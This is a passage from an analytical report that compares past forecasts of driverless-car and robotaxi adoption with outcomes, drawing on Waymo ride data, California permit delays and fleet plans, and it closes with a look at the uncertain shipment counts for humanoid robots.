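| 2060s | 80–100% | 40–60% | 50–80% |

Bansal and Kockelman quote Litman's 2015 forecast that driverless cars would make up about 50 percent of sales, 30 percent of vehicles and 40 percent of travel by 2040. Those figures are exactly the midpoints of the ranges he now gives for the 2050s. Over 11 years, Litman delayed this part of the forecast by about a decade without changing the shape of the curve.

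In his summary, he says half of new vehicles could be autonomous by 2045, but in his table the share doesn't reach half until the 2050s. Based on the 2045 date, his forecast has slipped only five years since 2015.

The slow pace of Litman's curve is plausible, given how long safety features take to spread through the cars on the road. The starting date is more doubtful, because nobody is close to selling a Level 5 car. Robotaxis are also a minor part of the forecast, because Litman focuses on what private owners can buy. He expected self-driving taxis to become widely available perhaps by the 2030s, and his April 2026 edition still described autonomous vehicles as in "development and testing stages". By then Waymo was giving more than a million paid rides a month in California.

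### What analysts projected

Market research firms published some of the most precise figures. In June 2016, IHS Automotive forecast that companies would sell nearly 600,000 autonomous vehicles worldwide in 2025 (Collision Repair, 2016). It expected sales to then grow by 43 percent a year and reach 21 million in 2035 (Korosec, 2016). Two years earlier, IHS had forecast about 12 million for 2035.

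Six months after the IHS forecast, Juniper Research predicted that 14.5 million self-driving cars would be produced in 2025, with more than 22 million self-driving consumer vehicles in use (Michell, 2016, *Self-driving cars to reach 14.5 million by 2025, says new study*). Its production forecast was 24 times IHS's for the same year, probably in part because the two firms counted different kinds of car.

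Only a few thousand robotaxis were in service worldwide at the end of 2025. If "autonomous" meant a car that needs no driver, the IHS forecast was around a hundred times too high and Juniper's was thousands of times too high. Both forecasts would be closer if the term also included cars that drive themselves on some roads while a person stands ready to take over, but Juniper's would still be far off.

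The IHS projection for 2035 is exponential rather than an S-curve, because it has sales growing at a constant 43 percent a year. It also depends almost entirely on the 2025 figure. If that figure were 5,000 vehicles instead of 600,000, the same growth rate would give about 180,000 in 2035. To reach 21 million from 5,000, sales would have to grow by 130 percent a year for ten years.

### What companies promised

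Carmakers and ride-hailing companies gave dates for their own products, so they should have known more than outsiders did.

| Date | Who | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Ford | A high-volume driverless car in ride services in 2021 | Never happened; Ford stopped funding its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder | Self-driving cars give most Lyft rides within five years | Almost none did by 2021 |
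| November 2017 | General Motors | A large robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, on a small scale |

Zimmer also predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025.

The broader expectation about when services would start was much more accurate. *Autonomous Car Mobility Services a $120 Billion Business by 2025* (Valerio, 2016) reported that almost everyone expected commercial self-driving services before the end of the decade, whereas experts in 2005 had expected commercial autonomous cars around 2040. Waymo launched publicly in Phoenix in October 2020, within months of the end of the decade. But such services grew much more slowly than people had expected.

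The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says that 18 of them had come due by the end of 2025 and that none of those had come true, even late. He doesn't count a car as self-driving if a remote worker sometimes helps it, so a more lenient judge might accept a few of the promises as fulfilled late. The 18 failures are also weaker evidence than 18 independent failures would be, because the companies were all waiting for much the same technology.

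Musk has made the longest run of promises:

| Date | Promise |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving for owners in Texas and California in 2025 |
| October 2025 | Robotaxis in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of the year |

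Tesla missed all five targets. Musk set the one for the end of 2025 only about two months ahead, so the difficulty of long-range forecasting can't explain that miss. At the end of the year, Tesla had a robotaxi service in Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat on customers' rides, and a ride service in the San Francisco area with human drivers. Brooks notes that in October Musk had also spoken of having 500 vehicles in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was talking about doubling the fleet, to about 60.

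Musk did get one date right when he said in October 2024 that Tesla would start making the Cybercab before 2027. That promise may have been easier to keep because a company has more control over its own factory than over how fast software becomes safe.

Executives also have reasons to sound confident, so their promises may not reflect what engineers privately believed. Litman points out that most optimistic predictions come from people with a financial interest in the industry, who tend to draw on experience with phones and digital cameras rather than cars.

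### What the experts told McKinsey

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed industry leaders three times, so we can follow how their expectations changed. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* covers the 2021 survey of 75 executives, *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* covers the 2023 survey, and *Where to next?* covers the 2025 survey.

| Use | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
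| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | by 2030 | 2030 |
| Driverless trucks | 2026 or later | 2028–2031 | 2032 |

According to McKinsey, expected dates slipped by an average of two to three years between the first two surveys and by one to two years between the last two. The 2025 survey restates the 2023 robotaxi date as 2029, which makes the latest robotaxi slip one year. By the 2023 survey's original wording, the date may not have slipped.

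Respondents in 2021 also expected private cars to start driving themselves unsupervised on highways by 2024 or 2025. No carmaker was selling such a car by the end of 2025. Start-ups had been more optimistic about these dates than established companies.

The robotaxi forecast is harder to judge because "at scale" has no number attached and its meaning seems to have changed. In 2021 McKinsey used it to describe the earliest large services, probably in city centers with good weather. The 2025 article refers to a global rollout, but also reports more than 700,000 fully autonomous rides a week in the United States and China. Many people would call that large scale, and by that standard the 2021 respondents were about right.

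The surveys also undermine the models of private buyers. Experts now expect robotaxis, not private cars, to be the first commercial use of Level 4 driving. In 2025 the largest group, 49 percent, thought the mass market for private cars in 2035 would center on systems that a driver must still supervise. If they are right, a curve for household purchases won't rise much for at least another decade, however many robotaxis are on the road.

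### Brooks's dated predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He originally had in mind cars that people would also drive themselves at other times, but the table leaves out that condition.

| Prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
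| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo was in 5 at the end of 2025 and 15 by August 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo had such a service in San Francisco in 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Not yet |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | Not yet |

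The ten-city prediction was excellent. It contradicted what executives were saying at the time and was only about a year too early. But the prediction for 2032 was eight years too pessimistic, at least from a passenger's point of view. Brooks acknowledges that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" what he described, but he doesn't fully concede the point, because remote workers help the cars and the cars can't always stop exactly where a passenger wants.

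His objection is a fair criticism of the original promise of cars that need no help, but Waymo's cars seem to need less help than he assumed. In January 2026 he wrote that robotaxis were believed to need help every few miles. Waymo later reported in its California filings that its cars needed help roughly every 200 miles.

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who predicted that nothing would happen before 2100 would have a nearly perfect record for decades, so these forecasts deserve credit only if the event follows fairly soon after the date.

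In mid-2026, Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, argues that Waymo would go from five cities to ten in 2026 and couldn't then quintuple in 2027. But by August, FutureSearch counted 15 cities. Waymo had roughly tripled in eight months, and would need to slightly more than triple again by the end of 2027 to reach 50. Brooks called the result too soon, but he is still likely to be right because the next 35 cities include snowy ones and regulators have become warier.

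Brooks may also have underestimated Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its robotaxis were not on a path to becoming a real service, and that the version without a steering wheel, the Cybercab, was years from realistic deployment. Eight months later, Cybercabs were carrying passengers in Austin. The fleet is still small and in one city, so he could argue that it doesn't count.

Other skeptics made the simpler mistake of generalizing from one company's suspension. California had suspended only Cruise, and in January 2024 Waymo was still operating and its ridership was about to rise sharply. That month, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described robotaxi skeptics as "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered the cars off the streets, and quoted Brooks's warning that an AI winter might be near.

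### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten American cities by July 2023, and he then made about a dozen similar bets. He reports in *Self driving car bets* (Christiano, 2023) that he lost. In his view, the first city that might have qualified was Phoenix, in 2022.

He had given ten cities a 60 percent chance in April 2016, lowered that to between 50 and 60 percent in mid-2017, and was below 50 percent by 2018. Looking back, he thought 30 to 40 percent would have been a better starting estimate, and 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60.

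One result can't settle that, because the most pessimistic forecast always scores best when an event doesn't happen, whether or not it was reasonable beforehand. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.36, 35 percent scores 0.12 and 10 percent scores 0.01. A dozen lost bets add little, because nearly all of them depended on the same event.

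Christiano disputes that everyone was wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he talked to thought even 50 percent was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He attributes the impression of optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. If his acquaintances were typical, a survey of engineers in 2016 would have been a much better guide than their employers' announcements.

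Even in July 2023, people disagreed about which cities to count. One commenter listed eight where Cruise was operating, had announced a service or seemed to be planning one, and asked whether they counted. Others doubted several of them because of waiting lists and night-only hours. Four months later, Cruise wasn't running a driverless service anywhere.

In the same discussion, Christiano gave a new median estimate of two and a half years, or January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and fifteen by August 2026, so depending on how many of those are among the 50 largest, he was probably off by less than a year. It was one of the best forecasts, and he made it just before the pessimism that followed Cruise's collapse.

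### How fast did the dates slip?

To compare forecasters who revised their dates, we can calculate each one's slip, which is the number of years the date moved later divided by the number of years between the two forecasts. A slip of 1 means the event stayed the same number of years away, and a negative slip means the new date was earlier.

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date | Slip per year |
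|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, first commercial use | 2040 (said in 2005) | 2020 (said in 2016) | −1.8 |
| Christiano, ten US cities | mid-2023 (said in 2016) | early 2026 (said in 2023) | 0.3 |
| Litman, half of new sales | 2040s (said in 2015) | 2050s (said in 2026) | 0.9 |
| Musk, self-driving Teslas | end of 2017 (said in 2015) | end of 2025 (said in 2024) | 0.9 |
| McKinsey, robotaxis at scale | 2026 (said in 2021) | 2030 (said in 2025) | 1.0 |
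| McKinsey, driverless trucks | 2026 (said in 2021) | 2032 (said in 2025) | 1.5 |

These figures are rough. The 2021 McKinsey respondents said "2026 or later", so they may have expected a date after 2026, which would make the slip smaller. The milestone Musk promised changed from one forecast to the next, and Litman's figure would be about 0.5 if we used the date in his summary.

If a forecast date is H years away and keeps slipping by s years per year, the remaining wait shrinks by only 1 − s each year. The event then takes

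H / (1 − s)

years to arrive, as long as s is below 1. McKinsey's 2025 respondents expected large-scale robotaxis in five years. At the slip of 0.5 between the last two surveys, the wait would be ten years, until 2035. At the slip of 1.0 over the whole period, they would never arrive.

That last result is absurd for a service that was already giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so extrapolating slips mechanically is unreliable. Slips are more useful for setting the width of a forecast's range. For a fleet expected to double every year, a four-year slip like McKinsey's would make the forecast 16 times too high.

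## Have robotaxi fleets followed a logistic curve so far?

Growth in Waymo's rides has slowed roughly as it would on a logistic curve, but probably not because Waymo is running out of customers. When growth slowed in 2026, Waymo still had a small share of the market, was waiting for a permit, had lost access to freeways and was adding few cars. It reportedly plans to buy cars much faster. If it does, and people want the rides, growth will speed up again, which can't happen on a logistic curve. Growth at Baidu's robotaxi service in China has already slowed and then sped up again.

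### Rides across the United States

Waymo reports its number of weekly paid rides at irregular intervals, usually when it passes a round number. The first three figures in the table below come from *Waymo is growing exponentially* (Lee, 2024), the April 2025 figure from Visual Capitalist, and the December figure from a letter by one of Waymo's investors.

| Period | Weekly paid rides | Doubling time |
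|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to May 2024 | 10,000 to 50,000 | 3.9 months |
| May to August 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 3 months |
| August 2024 to April 2025 | 100,000 to 250,000 | 6.1 months |
| April to December 2025 | 250,000 to 450,000 | 9.4 months |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 450,000 to 500,000 | 20 months |
| March to November 2026 | 500,000 to "more than half a million" | unclear |

Growth had been slowing since August 2024, and the announced figures show almost none after March 2026. The latest figure, which Waymo gave Sataua in November, is only "more than half a million". If the actual number was 550,000, rides would take almost five years to double at the pace since March.

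The true number of weekly rides may be higher, because Waymo could be repeating an old milestone. We can estimate it from the size of the fleet. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's count of Waymo's cars in each city, which adds up to at least 3,800, including about 2,100 in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. In September, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, or 170 for each car in those two areas. If the 1,700 cars elsewhere were just as busy, the national total was about 650,000 rides a week. If they were half as busy, it was about 500,000.

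Even 650,000 would mean a doubling time of 16 months since March. (Herger's own estimate of 4 million rides a month, or about 920,000 a week, is too high because it treats California's total as the Bay Area's.)

Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week when its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, described its target of a million a week by the end of 2026, according to The Mercury News' *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026). Axios later reported that Waymo was on track to reach the target. Waymo will almost certainly miss it, because it was giving somewhere between 500,000 and 650,000 rides a week in the fall.

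The target was close to an exponential projection. If weekly rides had kept growing at the same percentage rate as from April to December 2025, they would have reached 1.01 million in November 2026.

A logistic curve would have done much better. The figures for August 2024, April 2025 and December 2025 are eight months apart, so we can use the three-point formula applied earlier to California, which gives a ceiling of 679,000 rides a week. The curve gives 513,000 for March 2026, when Waymo reported 500,000. For September it gives about 600,000, which is inside the range estimated from the fleet.

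This success is less impressive than it looks, because the ceiling depends heavily on the December figure, which is rounded. A figure of 400,000 would have given a ceiling of 500,000, and a figure of 500,000 would have given a ceiling of a million. An error of that size is quite possible, since the Mercury News's figure of 400,000 is more recent than the investor's 450,000.

The curve also fits the earlier data badly. It estimates 18,000 rides a week for August 2023, when Waymo was providing 10,000, and 67,000 for May 2024, when Waymo was providing 50,000. The percentage growth rate in the first year was higher than the curve allows, and it rose further in the summer of 2024, which can't happen on a logistic curve.

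California's monthly data show the same thing. Rides there grew by 9 or 10 percent in April 2024 and by 56 percent in May. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, links the surge that year to Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles and the end of its waiting list in San Francisco. Neither change depended on how many people had already tried the service.

### The dispute over California

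The debate about whether Waymo was slowing has mostly been about California. Hubbard's newsletter, the *Driverless Digest*, has examined the question four times in 2026.

The first article found that growth had slowed in the first quarter. Matthew Raifman replied in a second article that the curve was flattening, but that weak demand wasn't enough to explain it. The third found that weekly rides had fallen in May and June. Hubbard suggested that this might be because Waymo stopped using freeways in May, and that if so, the next batch of data should show rides recovering and the average trip getting longer again.

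| 2026 | Rides per week in California |
|---|---|
| April (the spring peak) | 330,400 |
| June | 315,000 |
| July and August (average) | 288,000 |
| September | 357,000 |

Both tests gave the results Hubbard had hoped for. Rides rose 24 percent in September to a record, and the average trip lengthened from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third.

These numbers give both sides of the dispute some support. People who thought Waymo had hit its ceiling in the spring were wrong. But September's figure was only 8 percent above April's, and at that rate the service would take almost four years to double.

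Growth over a full year is less sensitive to one weak summer. California rides rose by about 182 percent in the year to September 2025, according to *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California* (Donnelly, 2025). They rose by 50 percent the following year, so the doubling time went from 8 months to about 20. Raifman was right that growth was flattening, despite the September record.

Ride growth has slowed, which an average over the whole history would hide. Abdelhalim calculates that rides grew by an average of 15 percent a month from August 2023 to December 2025. At that rate, rides in September 2026 would have been about four times the monthly average for the last quarter of 2025, but they were only 23 percent above it.

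### Why did growth slow?

**Saturation**, the explanation a logistic curve assumes, is the weakest candidate. Waymo's September rides were about 6 percent of what Uber and Lyft provide in California, and a company that had run out of customers couldn't have grown 24 percent in a single month. Waymo could still be close to saturation in parts of San Francisco, where it has operated longest, but outsiders can't check because it redacts the number of trips in each census tract.

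Waymo paused freeway rides from late May to late July, which explains part of the summer slowdown. The pause affected five areas, which contain about 3,100 of Waymo's 3,800 cars.

However, growth was already slowing in the first quarter, before the pause. The pause also can't by itself explain why July and August were another 9 percent lower than June, since it covered all of June and freeway service was returning in August. Summer may be a slow season for ride-hailing. Rides rose by two thirds between June and August 2024, but the service was expanding fast enough then to hide any seasonal dip.

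The average trip in the third quarter was also longer than in May, before most of the pause, although freeways were available for only part of the quarter. Hubbard thinks airport trips and a larger service area may have contributed.

California's November order barring Waymo from freeways will be another test. If rides on surface streets hold up this winter, the pause probably mattered less in the summer than it seemed.

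Permits held back expansion. To charge for rides in a new part of California, Waymo needs approval first from the DMV and then from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which reviews its passenger safety plan. The dates come from the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Expansion | DMV approval | Waymo files with the commission | Commission approval | Days from filing to approval |
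|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| San José and nearby areas | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

The third approval took almost five months longer than the second. The commission waited until May to ask Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders when service breaks down. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee had protested, partly because stalled cars might block buses and trolleys, but the commission's staff ruled their objections outside the scope of the review. Waymo also caused some of the delay by taking 68 days to file after the DMV's approval, compared with eight or nine days on the previous occasions.

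The same application covered the Ojai, Waymo's new Chinese-made van. Waymo couldn't charge Californians for rides in the Ojai until the commission approved it, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026), so counts of paid rides may have missed some of the summer's trips.

A permit can have a large effect on rides, which tripled in the four months after the Los Angeles approval. The 2026 approval covers roughly 40,000 square miles and 25 million residents, according to The Autonomy Economy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026). But a late permit can only explain why Waymo didn't gain riders in new places, not why it lost rides where it already operated.

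**Too few cars** is a good explanation for what limited growth up to early 2026. According to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025), the company was giving 250,000 rides a week in spring 2025 with just over 1,500 cars, or about 167 rides per car. Axios put the fleet at about 3,000 in 2026, when Waymo had reached ten cities. If that was the fleet in March, each car was still giving about 167 rides a week, or 24 a day, and rides had doubled because the number of cars had.

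This doesn't prove that cars were the limit, because Waymo may have been buying just enough of them to meet demand. In every quarter of 2025, Waymo fulfilled 95 or 96 percent of the trips Californians requested, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, so serving every request would have added only about 5 percent to its rides there. But people who open the app, see a long wait or a high fare and close it again aren't counted as requests, so the shortage could have been much larger.

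By the third quarter of 2026, Waymo seemed to have more cars than it could fill. Its cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a rider, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half. Hubbard's first possible explanation is that the fleet kept growing while demand was weak.

The national fleet counts don't fit that very well. A recall in May covered about 3,800 cars, according to Newswav's *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US*, and Waymo had about 4,000 in October. The comparison is loose because recalls can include cars that aren't carrying passengers, but it suggests the fleet grew slowly over the summer. Waymo may instead have moved cars into California or driven existing ones more. Hubbard also suggests some of the empty driving was preparation for the new territory, which would make it temporary.

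Most likely, a slowly growing fleet and a late permit held back growth in the first half of the year, and the freeway pause then reduced rides for a few months. Saturation probably played little part.

### What a logistic curve leaves out

A logistic curve represents only one of these explanations, saturation. A pause in freeway service lowers the ceiling for two months. A late permit delays an increase in the ceiling. A shortage of cars limits how many rides Waymo can add in a month, regardless of the ceiling. And if a fleet outgrows demand, cars and riders need separate curves.

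A fitted logistic treats all of these as an approach to the ceiling, so the national curve could forecast 2026 fairly well with a ceiling of 679,000 rides a week, even though nothing in the market stops Waymo at that number. For the forecast to be right again in 2027, something would have to keep holding Waymo back, though not necessarily the same thing.

The Autonomy Economy's forecast had a different weakness, which was its reliance on freeway access. In August, it projected that California rides would pass 2 million a month by the first quarter of 2027 because robotaxis were back on freeways and could operate in 18 counties, but they lost freeway access again three months later.

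### Rides, miles or money

The answer also depends on what we count. The next table uses Hubbard's figures to compare California's third quarter of 2026 with its second. The changes in passenger miles and empty miles follow from the other changes.

| Measure | Change from second to third quarter |
|---|---|
| Rides | −3% |
| Miles with a passenger | about +5% |
| All miles | +18% |
| Miles without a passenger | about +38% |

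Waymo had stopped growing if measured by rides, but was growing fast enough to double in about a year if measured by all miles. Of the four measures, passenger miles probably best reflect how much transportation people got.

The gap between rides and total miles is new. Abdelhalim found that both grew by an average of 15 percent a month through 2025. The share of miles with a passenger rose from 36 percent in the first month to 55–57 percent by mid-2025, then stayed in that range. Until 2026, a forecaster would therefore have drawn much the same curve from either measure.

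The financial results are less encouraging. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, reports Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. Its revenue was only 8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (商傳媒, 2026). Waymo's California rides, by contrast, were up 53 percent. But Other Bets includes other businesses, and a decline in one of them could have hidden much faster growth at Waymo.

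Cumulative totals are the least useful measure because they can never fall. Waymo had passed 300 million driverless miles by October (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). A chart of that total would show steady progress through the summer, even though rides declined.

### The plan for 20,000 cars

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, October 2026) reported that Waymo intended to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of a $5 billion loan. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Reuters, 2026) gave an intermediate target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. The information came from unnamed people familiar with the plans, and Waymo didn't immediately comment.

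Overall, the fleet would double about every six months. But the plan isn't evenly spread.

| Period | Cars added | Cars added per week |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 to October 2026 (actual) | 2,500 | 33 |
| October to December 2026 (plan) | 4,000 | about 380 |
| 2027 (plan) | 12,000 | about 230 |

Waymo would have to add cars almost twelve times as fast for the remaining ten weeks of 2026 as it had over the previous year and a half, and then seven times as fast throughout 2027. The 2026 pace looks very hard to reach unless Waymo already had thousands of finished cars waiting to enter service.

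The fleet has been doubling about once a year. At that rate, Waymo would have about 9,000 cars at the end of 2027. If it instead kept adding 33 cars a week, it would have about 6,100. Both figures are far below 20,000, but neither accounts for the $5 billion or the permit for 18 counties, so they serve better as a lower range than as a forecast.

The plan also shows why the million-ride target was out of reach. At 167 rides per car a week, a million weekly rides would take about 6,000 cars. With 4,000, each car would have to give 36 rides a day instead of 24. If Waymo reached 20,000 cars and kept them equally busy, it would give 3.3 million rides a week, almost five times the ceiling of the national logistic curve.

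Waymo probably could not keep the cars that busy, given how many empty miles it already drives. It would also need more staff and buildings to support them. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, points out that more cars need more remote workers, and Axios names charging and maintenance as possible limits. Adding 12,000 cars in a year would mean an average of 800 for each of the 15 cities where Waymo now operates, about three times the pace BCG considers normal. Waymo could lower that average by expanding to more cities, but it starts with few cars in each new city. In September, it had only dozens each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

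If the plan succeeds, the fleet's annual growth rate will have risen from about 100 percent to about 280 percent. That would be inconsistent with a logistic curve, on which percentage growth falls over time.

### Other operators

Waymo's rivals are at very different stages, and the Chinese companies' figures here are about a year old.

| Operator | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, October 2025 | Commercial service in China; paid driverless rides in Dubai |
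| Pony.ai | 961 robotaxis, November 2025 | Commercial service in China; supervised rides in Zagreb |
| WeRide | nearly 750 robotaxis, October 2025 | Commercial service abroad; California permit that rules out fares |
| Tesla | more than 300 Cybercabs in Austin, November 2026 | Driverless in Texas; human drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Zoox (Amazon) | at most 2,500 new vehicles a year under its federal exemption | Paid rides in Las Vegas since August 2026; free rides in San Francisco |

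Including Tesla's Bay Area cars inflates its fleet count, because they aren't robotaxis. The Autonomy Economy explains that Tesla operates them under the kind of permit a limousine firm holds. In Austin, Tesla added 33 Cybercabs a week, which matches Waymo's average since May 2025. That pace is fast for a newcomer, but nine weeks of data is too little to fit a curve.

Zoox's limit is unusual because it is known in advance. Its vehicle has no steering wheel, so it needs the federal exemption, which has a yearly cap. Unless the rules change, Zoox's fleet can grow only linearly once it reaches that cap.

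Apollo Go has the longest record apart from Waymo's, and it shows that slowing growth would not prove Waymo has leveled off. According to Baidu's quarterly results, Apollo Go gave 474,000 rides in the third quarter of 2022, 821,000 a year later and 988,000 in the third quarter of 2024. Annual growth had fallen from 73 percent to 20 percent, and the three-point formula gives a ceiling of 1.05 million rides a quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, Apollo Go gave 3.1 million rides, about three times that ceiling. The earlier totals also included some rides with a safety operator on board, so driverless rides grew even faster than the totals did.

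### Is the industry's total smoother?

Growth in rides sped up and slowed down at different times for Waymo and Apollo Go between 2023 and 2025, so their total should grow more smoothly than either. The table shows weekly rides around August of each year. Apollo Go's figures are third-quarter averages, and Waymo's 2025 figure is an estimate halfway between its April and December announcements.

| | Waymo | Apollo Go | Both |
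|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10,000 | 63,000 | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 76,000 | 176,000 |
| 2025 | 335,000 | 238,000 | 573,000 |
| Growth, 2023 to 2024 | 10 times | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Growth, 2024 to 2025 | 3.4 times | 3.1 times | 3.3 times |

The total has grown much more steadily than either company's fleet, but it doesn't follow a logistic curve, because its percentage growth rose instead of falling. Two yearly changes are very little evidence, and the first total leaves out Cruise, which was still running in August 2023. Including Cruise would lower the first year's growth and increase the acceleration.

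American robotaxi totals do little to average out the ups and downs of individual companies, because Waymo provides nearly all the rides. The Autonomy Economy calculates that Waymo provides 100 percent of California's paid robotaxi rides, and its rivals elsewhere in the country are small. When Waymo stopped using freeways in November, nearly the whole American industry stopped using them. A forecast for American robotaxis will in effect be a forecast for Waymo until Tesla, Zoox or another company provides enough rides to make up for a bad quarter at Waymo.

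## Can an S-curve date the mass production of humanoid robots?

An S-curve can't yet date the mass production of humanoid robots, because that date depends on when the robots become reliable enough for ordinary work, which we can't learn from shipment figures. Manufacturers shipped a few thousand humanoids in 2024 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, a rise that resembles the start of an S-curve. But most buyers wanted them for shows, research or collecting training data, while the long-range forecasts assume that they will do ordinary work.

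Mass production here means a million robots a year, the capacity Tesla plans for its Optimus line in Fremont, California.

### How many humanoids have manufacturers shipped?

Most estimates for 2024 are between 2,000 and 3,000 robots worldwide. The table shows shipments since then. The 2025 column uses estimates by the research firm Omdia, reported by TechNode (2026) and Robotics and Automation News (2026). The 2026 columns use counts by a rival firm, Counterpoint Research (2026), including third-quarter shares from Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). "About" mostly marks figures calculated from rounded market shares.

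| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | 5,168 | about 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree (China) | 4,200 | more than 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTech (China) | 1,000 | about 970 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot (China) | not listed | more than 1,100 | about 800 |
| Figure (US) | about 260 | not listed | not listed |
| Agility (US) | about 130 | not listed | not listed |
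| Tesla (US) | about 130 | not listed | not listed |
| World | about 13,000 | more than 22,000 | more than 16,000 |

None of these lists gives a figure for 1X, which began taking $20,000 orders for its home robot, NEO, in October 2025.

Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in the third quarter were about 45 percent higher than the quarterly average for the first half. More than half of the increase came from UBTech, while AgiBot's quarterly shipments fell slightly. Robots for parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Because so few companies make these robots, one company's new product can change the shape of the worldwide shipment curve.

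### Why the counts disagree

At least five organizations have counted humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026, and the highest count is more than twice the lowest. Smart Analytics Global found 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint found 22,000. The research firm IDC found nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry group put the country's shipments above 40,000 but did not disclose how the group counted them.

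Some of the gap probably comes from differing definitions of a humanoid. Many have wheels instead of legs, and some are the size of a child. Counters also have to choose whether to count robots when they are built, shipped or sold. 廖 reports from Unitree's prospectus that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Omdia's estimate of 4,200 was well below all three.

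A company that keeps its robots can appear near the top of one ranking and be missing from another, and Tesla is the extreme case. Supply-chain sources quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Elon Musk fails to deliver on his Cybercab and Optimus promises* (2026) said Tesla had built close to 1,000 Optimus robots before production stopped in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) put Tesla's share of the year's installations at nearly 5 percent, or just under 800 robots. A chart published by Voronoi shows about 150 shipped, and FutureFive Australia describes the robot as still in internal testing.

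These differences greatly affect a fitted curve. Suppose makers shipped 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and will ship 54,000 in 2026, assuming the fourth quarter matches the third. The ceiling from the three-point formula used earlier for Waymo's rides then depends on whose 2025 figure we use.

| Robots shipped in 2025 | Ceiling, robots per year |
|---|---|
| 18,000 (IDC) | 71,000 |
| 16,000 (Counterpoint) | 84,000 |
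| 13,000 (Omdia) | 178,000 |

If the 2024 figure were 3,250 instead of 2,500, Omdia's number would give no ceiling at all.

### Who is buying them?

More than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or producing training data, according to Counterpoint Research. About 19 percent greeted and guided customers or served them in places such as pharmacies. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and warehouses for 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. Manufacturing and warehouses had a smaller combined share in 2025, when performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85 percent, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

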